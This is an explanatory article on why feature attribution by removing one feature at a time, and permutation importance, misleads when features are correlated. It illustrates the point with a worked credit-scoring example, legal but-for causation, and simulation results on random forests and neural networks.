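# Why switching off one feature at a time misexplains a model's prediction when features are correlated

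## What it means to explain a prediction by switching a feature off

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring each input for its part in that output. If a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from income, debts and employment history, an attribution assigns part of that risk to each. The usual way to get these scores is to switch a feature off, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that work by removing features, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. The reasoning is much older than machine learning. Covert and colleagues trace it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", and psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for taking one event out of a story and seeing whether the ending changes.

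The approach works on almost any model because it needs only the model's outputs. But features in real data tend to be correlated, and changing one of two correlated features while leaving the other alone may give the model a case that could never occur. The scores may also depend on which of the two features the trained model happens to rely on.

### The comparison and its common forms

Write f for the model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) for the input whose prediction needs explaining. Each xⱼ is a feature, meaning one input variable, such as income, a word or a patch of an image. To score feature j, replace xⱼ with some other value rⱼ, keep every other feature as it was, and subtract:

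credit for feature j = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced by rⱼ)

A single-feature comparison changes only one feature and measures how much the prediction changes. If a bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for an applicant, and 0.22 when we replace the applicant's income with an average income, the comparison attributes 0.08 of the predicted risk to income.

The replacement value is there because most models cannot run with an input missing, so "off" has to mean "set to something else". That something else is the baseline. Its form varies with the kind of data:

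- For tables of numbers, the simplest baselines are zero and the feature's mean.
- For images, the analyst covers a patch with black or grey pixels, or blurs it. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so it removes the feature only in part.
- For text, the analyst deletes a word or puts a neutral placeholder in its position.
- Where a dataset is at hand, the analyst can draw many replacement values from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the other features, and average the outputs. This is marginal replacement.
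- To score a feature over a whole dataset, the analyst shuffles its column, so that each row receives some other row's value.

The choice of replacement value can change a feature's score substantially. A model may respond to the black patch that a zero baseline leaves in a photograph, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Covert and colleagues tested several replacement rules on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Over 256 predictions, fixed defaults (the mean, or the most common category) gave very different scores from rules that drew replacements from the data. So a credit of 0.08 for income is only meaningful if the baseline is reported with it.

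### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced the shuffled-column version in *Random Forests* (2001) for a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. Every resample leaves out some rows. For each tree, he shuffled one feature's values among the left-out rows, ran those rows down the tree and saved the classifications. He then compared the forest's votes with the true classes. The feature's importance was the percentage increase in misclassifications over the rate with all features intact.

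Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write the measure for any model and any loss L, where a loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is:

VIⱼ = Σᵢ { L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) }

Here i runs over the rows of the dataset and yᵢ is the true outcome for row i. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his collaborator Cutler dropped misclassification as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

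The measure is convincing in one of Breiman's own examples. He trained a forest to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and no other vote had a comparable effect. He then retrained the forest on that vote alone and got a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

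Permutation importance and the single-feature comparison share a mechanism, but they measure different things. The comparison concerns one applicant and the model's output for that applicant. Permutation importance concerns the model's average error, so it also depends on the true outcomes. (The literature calls the former kind of explanation local and the latter global.)

Single-feature comparisons and the dataset score can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model's output varies widely with a feature that is unrelated to the outcome and to the other features. The single-feature comparisons will show large differences, but shuffling the column won't change the expected squared error, because the feature adds the same amount of noise before and after the shuffle. Likewise, a feature that decides a few cases and is irrelevant to the rest will have a low dataset score.

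Some versions fall in between. Course slides on random forests from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, define a permutation score for a single case as the share of trees that misclassify the case with the feature shuffled, minus the share that misclassify it without shuffling. In the slides' example, 10% of the trees are wrong before shuffling. Shuffling one feature raises that to 11%, and shuffling another raises it to 35%, so the scores are 1 and 25 percentage points. This score is local, but it still measures error rather than how much the output changes.

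### Correlated features and hybrid inputs

Two features are dependent when knowing the value of one changes which values of the other are likely. Strictly, correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, but writers on explanation often use the word for any dependence.

A blood pressure reading has two numbers, the systolic pressure while the heart contracts and the diastolic pressure while it relaxes. They tend to rise and fall together across patients, and the systolic is always higher. Suppose a patient's reading is 160 over 100, and an analyst wants to know what the systolic pressure contributed to a model's estimate of her stroke risk. The analyst replaces 160 with the systolic value from another patient, whose reading is 95 over 60. The model then receives 95 over 100, which no patient could have because the systolic is lower than the diastolic.

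An input assembled in this way from more than one source is called a hybrid input (also a "synthetic" or "virtual" datapoint). Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the blood-pressure case and others, including people who finished high school before they were born and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. Some hybrids are merely improbable, such as a defendant with the youngest age and the most prior arrests on record. Others are ordinary, since swapping two patients' blood types may leave both records looking normal.

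Shuffling a column creates many hybrid inputs, which combine values from different rows. Hooker and Mentch consider a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. If the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The concern is that the model has seen no training data near such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

### When the comparison is sound

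There is a setting in which none of this matters. It has two conditions: the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms with one feature in each, and the features are independent. Take two features, so that f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), and write E for an average over the data. Then:

f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) − g₁(r₁)

E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁] − E[f(X)] = g₁(x₁) − E[g₁(X₁)] + { E[g₂(X₂) | X₁ = x₁] − E[g₂(X₂)] }

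The top line is the single-feature comparison. The term for x₂ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, so the credit for x₁ doesn't depend on the value of x₂. The same cancellation occurs with more features, and the credits add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. If the analyst draws r₁ from the data and averages, the credit becomes g₁(x₁) − E[g₁(X₁)]. For a linear model with coefficient β₁ and feature mean μ₁, that is β₁(x₁ − μ₁), which is the formula in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020).

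The last line instead measures how much the expected output changes when we learn only the value of x₁. Its final part, in curly brackets, is what we learn about x₂ from x₁. If the features are independent, that part is zero and the line again reduces to g₁(x₁) − E[g₁(X₁)].

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) give a matching result for permutation importance in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. They assume that the outcome is a sum of one-feature terms gⱼ(Xⱼ) plus noise, and that the model has recovered those terms exactly. Under squared error, the importance of feature j is then twice the variance of gⱼ(Xⱼ). The factor is two because shuffling replaces gⱼ(Xⱼ) with an independent draw from the same distribution, and the difference between two such draws has twice the variance of one.

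Neither the cancellation in the top line nor the result of Gregorutti and colleagues requires the features to be independent. In an additive model, g₁ is the same function whatever the other features' values, so even an impossible hybrid yields the right difference. But few models that people want explained are additive, and in a non-additive model the credit for one feature depends on the values of the others. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as their running example. With a baseline of (0, 0), switching off either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. The credits sum to 2, although the output differs by only 1 between the baseline and (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 0), the credits are 0 and 1.

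Mase and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an election. A candidate loses by 10,000 votes. One issue lost her 11,000 votes, and several others lost her as many. For each issue, it is true that she would have won without it, but these comparisons together don't determine how much of the defeat to attribute to each issue.

### How the function responds, and what the feature tells you

The two lines of algebra correspond to two questions about a prediction that people often fail to distinguish. The function question is how the model's output would change if someone set the feature to another value. The information question is what an observer can infer about the output from the feature's value, given how features vary together in the data. Chen and colleagues call answers to the function question "true to the model" and answers to the information question "true to the data".

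Both are reasonable things to want. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan, so only the bank's actual function matters to her. Changing a feature that the function ignores will not help her, however closely that feature is correlated with her income. Chen and colleagues contrast this with cancer researchers who fit a model to gene-expression data to find out which genes bear on a patient's response to a drug. They have no particular interest in the fitted model, since many other models would have done as well. If two genes carry the same signal, the researchers want to test both in the laboratory.

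Both questions are about the model's prediction, not about causes in the world. Mase and colleagues distinguish a feature's effect on the real outcome from its effect on the prediction, and note that a model may rely heavily on a feature that has no causal role in the outcome. Detecting such reliance is one of the better reasons to run an attribution.

When features are independent, the function question and the information question have the same answer, because no feature reveals anything about the others. When features are correlated, the answers can differ, and the work of Gregorutti and colleagues lets us calculate by how much. Suppose two features and an outcome each have variance 1, and each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If the features are independent of each other, the best linear prediction gives each a weight of 0.50, and each has a permutation importance of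 0.50. If they instead have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the weights fall to 0.26 and the importances to 0.14, even though each feature alone predicts the outcome exactly as well as before. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) calls this effect masking and treats it as a serious problem in a measure that is still widely used. Whether it is a fault depends on the question, because 0.14 correctly measures how strongly the function responds to each feature but is far too low as a measure of what each feature tells you about the outcome.

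Breiman found a gap in the other direction in 2001, using medical data on diabetes. Permutation importance ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second. He then retrained the forest on smaller sets of variables. With variable 2 alone, the error was 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2. The forest had split on both, so shuffling either one increased its error, even though variable 8 added almost nothing beyond variable 2.

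## A worked comparison: six models with the same predictions and different explanations

Suppose a bank has two counts of the payments each loan applicant has missed, one from its own files (x₁) and one from a credit agency (x₂). The counts agree for every applicant, so x₂ always equals x₁, and the table in effect holds one quantity twice. Here are six models that could turn the counts into a risk score:

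- A = 2x₁ uses only the bank's count.
- B = 2x₂ uses only the agency's count.
- C = x₁ + x₂ weights the two counts equally.
- D = 4x₁ − 2x₂ overweights the bank's count and corrects for this with a negative weight on the agency's.
- E = 2max(x₁, x₂) doubles the larger count.
- F = 2min(x₁, x₂) doubles the smaller count.

For a real applicant who has missed t payments, both counts are t, so all six models return 2t. The models therefore have the same accuracy on any sample of real applicants.

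### Switching off one count at a time

An applicant with one missed payment has the input (1, 1) and a score of 2. The baseline applicant has no missed payments, the input (0, 0) and a score of 0, so the difference to explain is 2.

To score x₁, we set it to 0, leave x₂ at 1 and run the model on (0, 1). Model A returns 0 instead of 2, so x₁ gets a credit of 2. To score x₂, we go back to (1, 1), set x₂ to 0 and run the model on (1, 0). Model A still returns 2, so x₂ gets a credit of 0. The table shows these steps for all six models.

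| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) | Credit for x₁ | Output at (1, 0) | Credit for x₂ | Sum of credits | Output at (0, 0) | Credit for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| B = 2x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| C = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
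| D = 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 2 | −2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| E = 2max(x₁, x₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| F = 2min(x₁, x₂) | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The applicant gets the same score from every model, but an analyst would explain it differently depending on the model. With model A, the analyst would tell her that the bank's own files account for her whole score, and with B, that the agency's record does. With D, the analyst would say that the missed payment on the agency's record lowered her risk score by 2, and with E, that neither record made any difference.

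All of these are correct answers to the function question, since A doesn't respond to x₂ and D responds negatively to it. But the answer to the information question is the same for all six models. An observer who learns that either count is 1 can conclude that the score is 2.

### Two outputs that the data never fixed

In every row of the table, the credit for x₁ is 2 − f(0, 1) and the credit for x₂ is 2 − f(1, 0). The hybrid inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) describe applicants whose two records disagree. The training data contains no such applicants, so no output on these inputs would have counted as an error during training.

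We can see how much freedom this leaves by writing all six models as one formula:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 + k)x₁ + (1 − k)x₂ + m|x₁ − x₂|

When the counts agree, the last term is zero and the rest adds up to 2t, whatever k and m are. The credits at (1, 1) are

credit for x₁ = 1 + k − m  
credit for x₂ = 1 − k − m

Models A, B, C and D have m = 0 and k = 1, −1, 0 and 3, respectively. Models E and F have k = 0, with m = 1 for E and m = −1 for F. Changing k moves credit from one feature to the other, and changing m raises or lowers both credits. So any two numbers can be the credits of a model that still predicts 2t for every real applicant. For example, k = 75 and m = −24 give credits of 100 and −50.

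Which of these models the bank ends up with depends on details of training, such as whether the procedure penalises large weights.

This also matters when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the two counts differed by one payment for one applicant in 1,000. Models A and C would then give those applicants scores that differ by 1, and the mean squared difference between the models over all applicants would be 0.001. A difference that small is hard to detect in an accuracy test unless the outcomes are almost free of noise. Yet the two counts get credits of 2 and 0 under A, and 1 and 1 under C.

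Switching off both counts together avoids the problem, because it compares (1, 1) with (0, 0), which are both real inputs. The difference is 2 for all six models. So the data determine the credit for the pair, but not how to split it between the two features.

The joint comparison may also be closer to what the applicant wants to know. If the agency copies its count from the bank, correcting an error in the bank's file will change both counts, and her score will fall by 2 under every model, including model B, where the bank's count gets no credit.

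### Redundancy and joint necessity

For models A to D, the two credits add up to 2, the amount that needs explaining. For E they add up to 0, and for F they add up to 4.

In Model E, the features are redundant, because the score is 2 if either record shows the missed payment. Removing one record changes nothing, so the comparison gives each feature zero credit, even though removing both would lower the score to 0. In Model F, both features are necessary, because the score is 0 if either record is clean. Removing either one therefore lowers the score to 0, and the comparison credits each feature with the whole score.

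A short calculation accounts for both totals. Define

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2020), Mase, Owen and Seiler give this as the two-feature term in a decomposition of a function around a fixed reference point. It measures the interaction, meaning the part of the output that we can't write as one contribution from x₁ plus another from x₂. Rearranging the definition gives

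credit for x₁ + credit for x₂ = { f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) } + I

The interaction I is zero for models A to D. For E it is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, which lowers the total to 0, and for F it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, which raises the total to 4. The single-feature comparison includes the whole interaction in each feature's credit, so the sum counts it twice.

An analyst could instead start at (0, 0) and switch features on. For A to D, this gives the same credits as before. For E, either count alone raises the score from 0 to 2, so the credits become 2 and 2. For F, neither count alone raises it, so they become 0 and 0. The two procedures therefore give opposite answers about E and F, and neither gives credits that sum to 2. (The Shapley value, which for two features is the average of the two procedures, gives 1 and 1 for both models but leaves the credits for A, B and D unchanged.)

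Whether two features are redundant also depends on the input and the baseline, so a report that calls them redundant needs to state both. Suppose the bank wants to explain why an applicant with no missed payments scores 0, against a baseline of (1, 1). Under E, changing either count to 1 raises her score to 2, so each clean record gets a credit of −2 and the credits sum to −4. Under F, changing only one count leaves her score at 0. For this applicant and baseline, the features are redundant under F and jointly necessary under E.

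Permutation importance combines the two directions, because shuffling raises some applicants' counts and lowers others'. Suppose half the applicants have no missed payments, half have one, and the true outcome is always 2t. If we shuffle each column in turn and measure the increase in mean squared error, the expected scores for x₁ and x₂ are:

| Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
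| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 8 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 |

E's importance scores are no longer zero, because shuffling gives some applicants with clean records a count of 1, and E outputs 2 for them. But E and F are now indistinguishable, and the importance scores still depend entirely on the models' outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A bank that used D would conclude that each count was at least as important as either count is under C, E or F.

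### The but-for test

Lawyers have long known the problem with model E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the usual test of whether a defendant's act caused a harm is whether the victim would have suffered the harm "but for" the act. A single-feature comparison is the same test applied to a model's output.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea in philosophy from David Hume in 1748 to David Lewis in 1973. In Lewis's version, one event causally depends on another if it would occur if the other did, and would not occur if the other did not. Mueller argues that researchers who study neural networks mostly take this theory for granted, and so systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect.

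In the standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the house would have burned down without it. Courts reject this conclusion, and if two culpable people each started one of the fires, both are liable. Model E has the same structure, with the missed payment on each record in place of a fire. Model F matches the more common case in which the harm required both acts. The but-for test works in that case, and the law commonly holds each person liable for the whole harm. Two people can each be liable for the whole harm without contradiction, but someone who wants to divide a score of 2 can't use credits of 2 and 2.

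Courts also distinguish merging fires from a case in which one fire arrives first. If the house has already burned down when the second fire reaches it, only the first fire caused the loss, although again neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. A model could similarly be a program that checks the bank's count first, returns 2 if that count is 1, and reads the agency's count only if the bank's count is 0. On the four inputs in the example, its outputs are the same as E's, so both features get zero credit. One could fairly argue that only the bank's count produced the score, but nobody could establish this without looking at the program.

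The test has another weakness. It requires us to imagine that the defendant hadn't acted but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, doesn't specify what would have happened instead. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor falls overboard and drowns. The answer depends on whether we imagine that the life preserver was intact or that heavy seas had destroyed it anyway. We make the same kind of decision when we choose a baseline for a feature in a model.

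Legal theorists have proposed several fixes, one of which is to describe the harm in more detail and ask whether the house would have burned at the same time and in the same way. This doesn't help with E, because its output is just the number 2 whichever record is missing.

A better-known fix is the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. It gives sensible results for the four inputs in the example. In E, each count alone guarantees a score of 2, so both are causes. In F, only the two counts together guarantee it, so both are again causes. In A, only x₁ is a cause.

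But NESS only determines whether a feature is a cause, not how much of the score to attribute to it. The result also depends on which inputs we treat as possible. If we allow only real applicants, a bank count of 1 guarantees an agency count of 1, and hence a score of 2 under all six models. Both features then pass the test in every model, including x₁ in model B.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

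Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, separate two problems that statisticians often treat with the same tools. The first, the effects of causes, is to predict what an intervention is likely to do, such as whether taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor makes type II diabetes more likely. The second, the causes of effects, is to determine whether an exposure and an outcome that have both already occurred in one individual are causally linked, such as whether Lipitor gave a particular patient diabetes. Dawid and Musio argue that only the second problem requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

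Mase and colleagues apply the distinction to models. The effects of causes are easy to find here because anyone with access to the model can change an input and read off the new output, whereas in medicine the outcome under the alternative treatment can't be observed. For model E, the table already contains all four outputs. But the question of why the applicant's score is 2 and not 0 concerns the causes of an effect. The four outputs don't settle it, because several different changes to the input bear on the answer and a rule is needed to combine them. The Lipitor case has a single suspected cause. Dawid and Musio mention only briefly that several competing causes bring further difficulties, and Mase and colleagues point out that feature attribution involves several competing causes.

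We can extend their election example. Suppose the candidate lost by 10,000 votes and only two issues hurt her, each of which lost her 11,000 votes. If just one of them had been absent, she would have won by 1,000, so each issue passes the but-for test, as in model F. Now suppose she lost by 12,000 votes, and the same two issues lost her 11,000 each. If just one had been absent, she would still have lost by 1,000, so neither issue passes, as in model E. She would have won only if both had been absent. Each issue lost her the same number of votes in both elections, but with a 2,000-vote change in the margin, the test goes from counting both issues as full causes to counting neither.

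The vote count is additive, because each issue accounts for 11,000 votes and together they account for the 22,000-vote difference from an election without them. The interaction comes from the cut-off between winning and losing. Many models have such a cut-off. For example, a bank may compute a risk score and refuse anyone above a certain value. Even if the score is additive, the decision can have redundant or jointly necessary features. In such cases, it's often clearer to explain the score and report the cut-off separately.

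### Which failures need correlated features

The election example does not depend on correlation, since the two issues could be entirely unrelated. The features can also be independent in Mase and colleagues' measles example. They take the probability of catching measles to be 0.90 for someone exposed and not immune, 0.03 for someone exposed and immune, and 0 for anyone not exposed. The 0.03 comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the other values are assumptions. All four combinations of exposure and immunity occur in real people, so a model could learn all of these probabilities from data.

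A person who is exposed and not immune has a predicted risk of 0.90, and a baseline person who is immune and not exposed has a risk of 0. Removing the first person's exposure lowers her risk to 0, so exposure gets a credit of 0.90. Making her immune instead lowers it to 0.03, so lack of immunity gets a credit of 0.87. The credits sum to 1.77, although the difference to explain is 0.90. Exposure and lack of immunity are close to jointly necessary for the risk, so each gets credit for nearly all of it, and more data would not change this.

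The importance of each feature also depends on the comparison group. Her exposure accounts for the whole difference of 0.90 between her and people who are neither exposed nor immune. If she is instead compared with people who are exposed and immune, the whole difference of 0.87 comes from her lack of immunity.

The disagreement among A, B, C and D, by contrast, does require dependent features. If applicants with counts of (0, 1) and (1, 0) were common, the four models would give them different scores, and the bank could find out which model was right. If the outcomes followed A, its credits of 2 and 0 would reflect a real fact about the applicants, that risk rises with the bank's count and not with the agency's.

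Models E and F have some of each problem. Their credits would still sum to 0 and 4 if the two counts were independent, because the interaction is part of the function. But with independent counts, the bank would at least know that there was an interaction. When the counts always agree, the bank can't use any applicant's data to distinguish C, E and F, so it can't tell whether its two records are redundant, jointly necessary or additive.

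## Checking whether the altered inputs could occur

In the bank example, no applicant has records that disagree, and we know this because we made the example up. An analyst with real data has to find out which altered inputs could occur. Accuracy tests don't help, because they use only real inputs.

### Unlikely, physically impossible and logically impossible inputs

Mase and colleagues describe hybrid inputs as unlikely, physically impossible or logically impossible:

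- An unlikely input could exist but rarely or never does. In a well-known dataset of house prices in 506 areas around Boston, some areas have a high crime rate and others have a large share of big residential lots, but none has both.
- A physically impossible input conflicts with how the world is. As Mase and colleagues note, combining one house's latitude with another's longitude may put the house in a body of water.
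- A logically impossible input contradicts itself. Hospital records may hold a patient's minimum, average and maximum blood oxygen, and a hybrid can have an average below the minimum. It can also have a minimum and a maximum that differ, although another field says that the hospital took only one measurement.

An area with high crime and large lots would have some house price, so more data might show whether the model's prediction for it is right. But a patient's average can't be below her minimum, so there is no outcome for the model to predict correctly, however much data the analyst collects.

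The three kinds also call for different checks. An analyst can find logical contradictions by writing down the rules that every record must obey and counting the hybrids that break them. This takes little effort and gives no false alarms, but it only covers rules that somebody thought of. Detecting physical impossibilities requires outside knowledge, such as a map. To find unlikely inputs, the analyst has to compare the hybrids with the data.

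Unrealistic inputs can arise even when the features are independent. For example, if the baseline is the average of all Titanic passengers, its value for sex lies between male and female. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar problem with replacement values from an evenly spaced grid. If most incomes are below $100,000 and one is $5 million, nearly all the grid values fall in the gap between them. So it helps to check the replacement values on their own before checking how they combine with other features.

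### How far out a hybrid lies

For two features that follow a joint normal distribution, we can calculate how unusual a hybrid is. Scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Among real rows with x₂ = 1, the mean of x₁ is r and its standard deviation is √(1 − r²). Now suppose we explain a row with x₂ = 1 by replacing x₁ with its overall mean of 0. The distance between the hybrid's x₁ and the mean for such rows, in standard deviations, is

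r / √(1 − r²)

Among real rows with x₂ = 1, the hybrid's x₁ value of 0 is 2.1 standard deviations from the mean at r = 0.9 and 7.0 at r = 0.99. About 4% of these rows are at least 2.1 deviations from the mean, so the hybrid at r = 0.9 is unusual but could well occur. Only about two in a trillion are at least 7.0 deviations away. Each value is ordinary on its own, since 0 is the most typical value of x₁ and 1 is a common value of x₂.

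The same calculation gives the share of rows that become unusual when we shuffle the whole column. Whatever the correlation, 5% of real rows have an x₁ more than two deviations from the value predicted from their x₂.

| Correlation r | Mean of x₁ when x₂ = 1 | Standard deviation of x₁ when x₂ = 1 | Distance of the hybrid (0, 1) | Shuffled rows more than two deviations out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5% |
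| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 84% |

With more than two features, the analyst can predict xⱼ from all the others by linear regression and divide the hybrid's distance from that prediction by the typical size of the regression's errors. Checking correlations only one pair at a time can miss impossible inputs. Suppose a table lists ten independent debts of similar size and their total. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each debt, but the ten debts together determine it exactly, so changing the total while holding the debts fixed always gives a contradiction.

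Two features can also have a low correlation even when some combination of their values never occurs. Mase and colleagues cite a case from Owen and Prieur in which two features can each be 0 or 1 but are never both 1. If 90% of rows are (0, 0) and 5% each are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the correlation is only −0.05. Shuffling a column would produce (1, 1) in only about one row in 400. But if we explain a row of (1, 0) by changing its second feature to 1, the whole credit for that feature depends on the model's output at (1, 1).

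### Why models go wrong in empty regions

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, separate two problems with permutation importance. The first is that the measure varies each feature independently of the others, and whether that makes sense depends on the application. This problem remains even if we know the true relationship exactly. The second is that analysts apply the measure to a fitted model, which may match the true relationship near the data but depart from it elsewhere. This is a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about the true relationship. Someone auditing the fitted model takes its outputs as given, though people separately dispute whether outputs far from the data are legitimate evidence in an audit.

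For a random forest, the departure comes from how a decision tree makes predictions:

1. A tree divides the space of inputs into rectangles, called leaves. Its output anywhere in a leaf is the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf.
2. If x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, the training rows lie in a diagonal band. There are no rows in the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, but some leaf has to cover it.
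3. Every leaf contains training rows, so the leaf that covers the corner must stretch as far as the band. Depending on the tree's splits, it reaches either the rows where both features are low or the rows where both are high.
4. The forest averages the trees, so its output in the corner is a mixture of outcomes from distant rows.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended only on x₁. They drew 200 rows in which x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, trained a forest on them, and repeated this 100 times. The forest's output depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, as it should, but it depended on both features in the corners without data.

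This inflates the importance of x₂. For example, suppose a row at (0.1, 0.1) has an outcome of 0.1, and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9. The true outcome is still 0.1. If three-quarters of the trees put the altered row in the same leaf as the low rows, they output about 0.1. If the rest put it in the same leaf as the high rows, they output about 0.9. The forest then returns their average, about 0.3, and the error of about 0.2 counts towards the importance of x₂.

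The bank's two records give an even simpler case. A tree needs only one split to separate applicants who have missed one payment from those who have missed none, and it can split on either count. For these applicants, a tree that splits on the bank's count is the same as model A, and one that splits on the agency's count is the same as model B. If half the trees split on each count, the forest is the same as model C. Each count then gets a credit of 1, even if the true risk depends only on the bank's count.

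In this case, the importance also depends on whether we score the forest or its trees. Suppose the true relationship is model C, so that each count has a permutation importance of 0.5. Scoring the forest as a whole gives the correct value. But one version of the measure scores each tree separately, on the rows left out of that tree's training, and averages the results. For the bank's count, half the trees score 2 and half score 0, so the average is 1, double the correct value.

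Neural networks fail in another way, because two networks that fit the real rows equally well can differ widely on other inputs. A network usually starts from random weights, and training adjusts them to fit the outcomes of the real rows. Hooker and Mentch plotted the outputs of trained networks as x₁ varied and the other features stayed fixed. The true relationship was a straight line, but when x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the curves differed considerably from it, even though each was an average over 50 simulations. Individual networks varied much more. Each simulation used new data as well as a new network, so the spread reflects both.

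Such errors tend to raise the importance score, even when they are as often too high as too low. Suppose the model is accurate on real rows, shuffling should change its output by δ, and the actual change is δ + e, where e is the extrapolation error. The squared error after shuffling is then

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e²

If e averages zero and is unrelated to δ, the middle term averages to zero, but e² is never negative, so the score is too high by the average of e². An irrelevant feature has δ = 0, so its score is entirely extrapolation error.

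### A simulation with known weights

To measure the effect on rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features, each spread uniformly between 0 and 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important). They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks. Based on the coefficients, x₆, x₇ and x₈ should rank 1, 2 and 3, x₁ to x₅ should tie with an average rank of 6, and x₉ and x₁₀ should rank 9 and 10.

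With a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model gave this order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although x₉'s coefficient is 20% larger. The linear model's order didn't change.

The simulation is a good test because the true relationship is additive, so the true outcome is known even for combinations that never occur in the data. The wrong ranks therefore can't come from a disagreement about what importance means. They do depend on the settings, since Hooker and Mentch used very little noise to make the effect easy to see.

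More data fully corrected the importance ranks only when the correlation was weak. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. With those coefficients, the two features should tie with x₈ at an average rank of 4. In small datasets, any correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. With strong correlations, the ranks improved as the dataset grew but never fell below 5.

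Hooker and colleagues warn that this can distort feature selection. Analysts often train a model, drop the least important features and train again. If correlated features score too high, the analyst may keep several that carry nearly the same information and drop others that would have improved the predictions more.

The linear model avoids this problem because it extends the same straight line everywhere. As with other additive models, a feature's permutation importance doesn't depend on its correlation with the other features, so the score is right if the fitted coefficient is right. In this simulation, the true relationship is linear, and the estimated coefficients of x₁ and x₂ have standard errors of only about 0.02.

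The exemption doesn't hold if either condition fails. If the true relationship is curved, a linear model can fit the band of real rows but be wrong in the corners. If the correlation is perfect, the data don't determine the coefficients. Models A to D in the bank example are all linear, but the credit for the bank's count ranges from 0 to 4 across them.

### A Boston neighbourhood with an average crime rate

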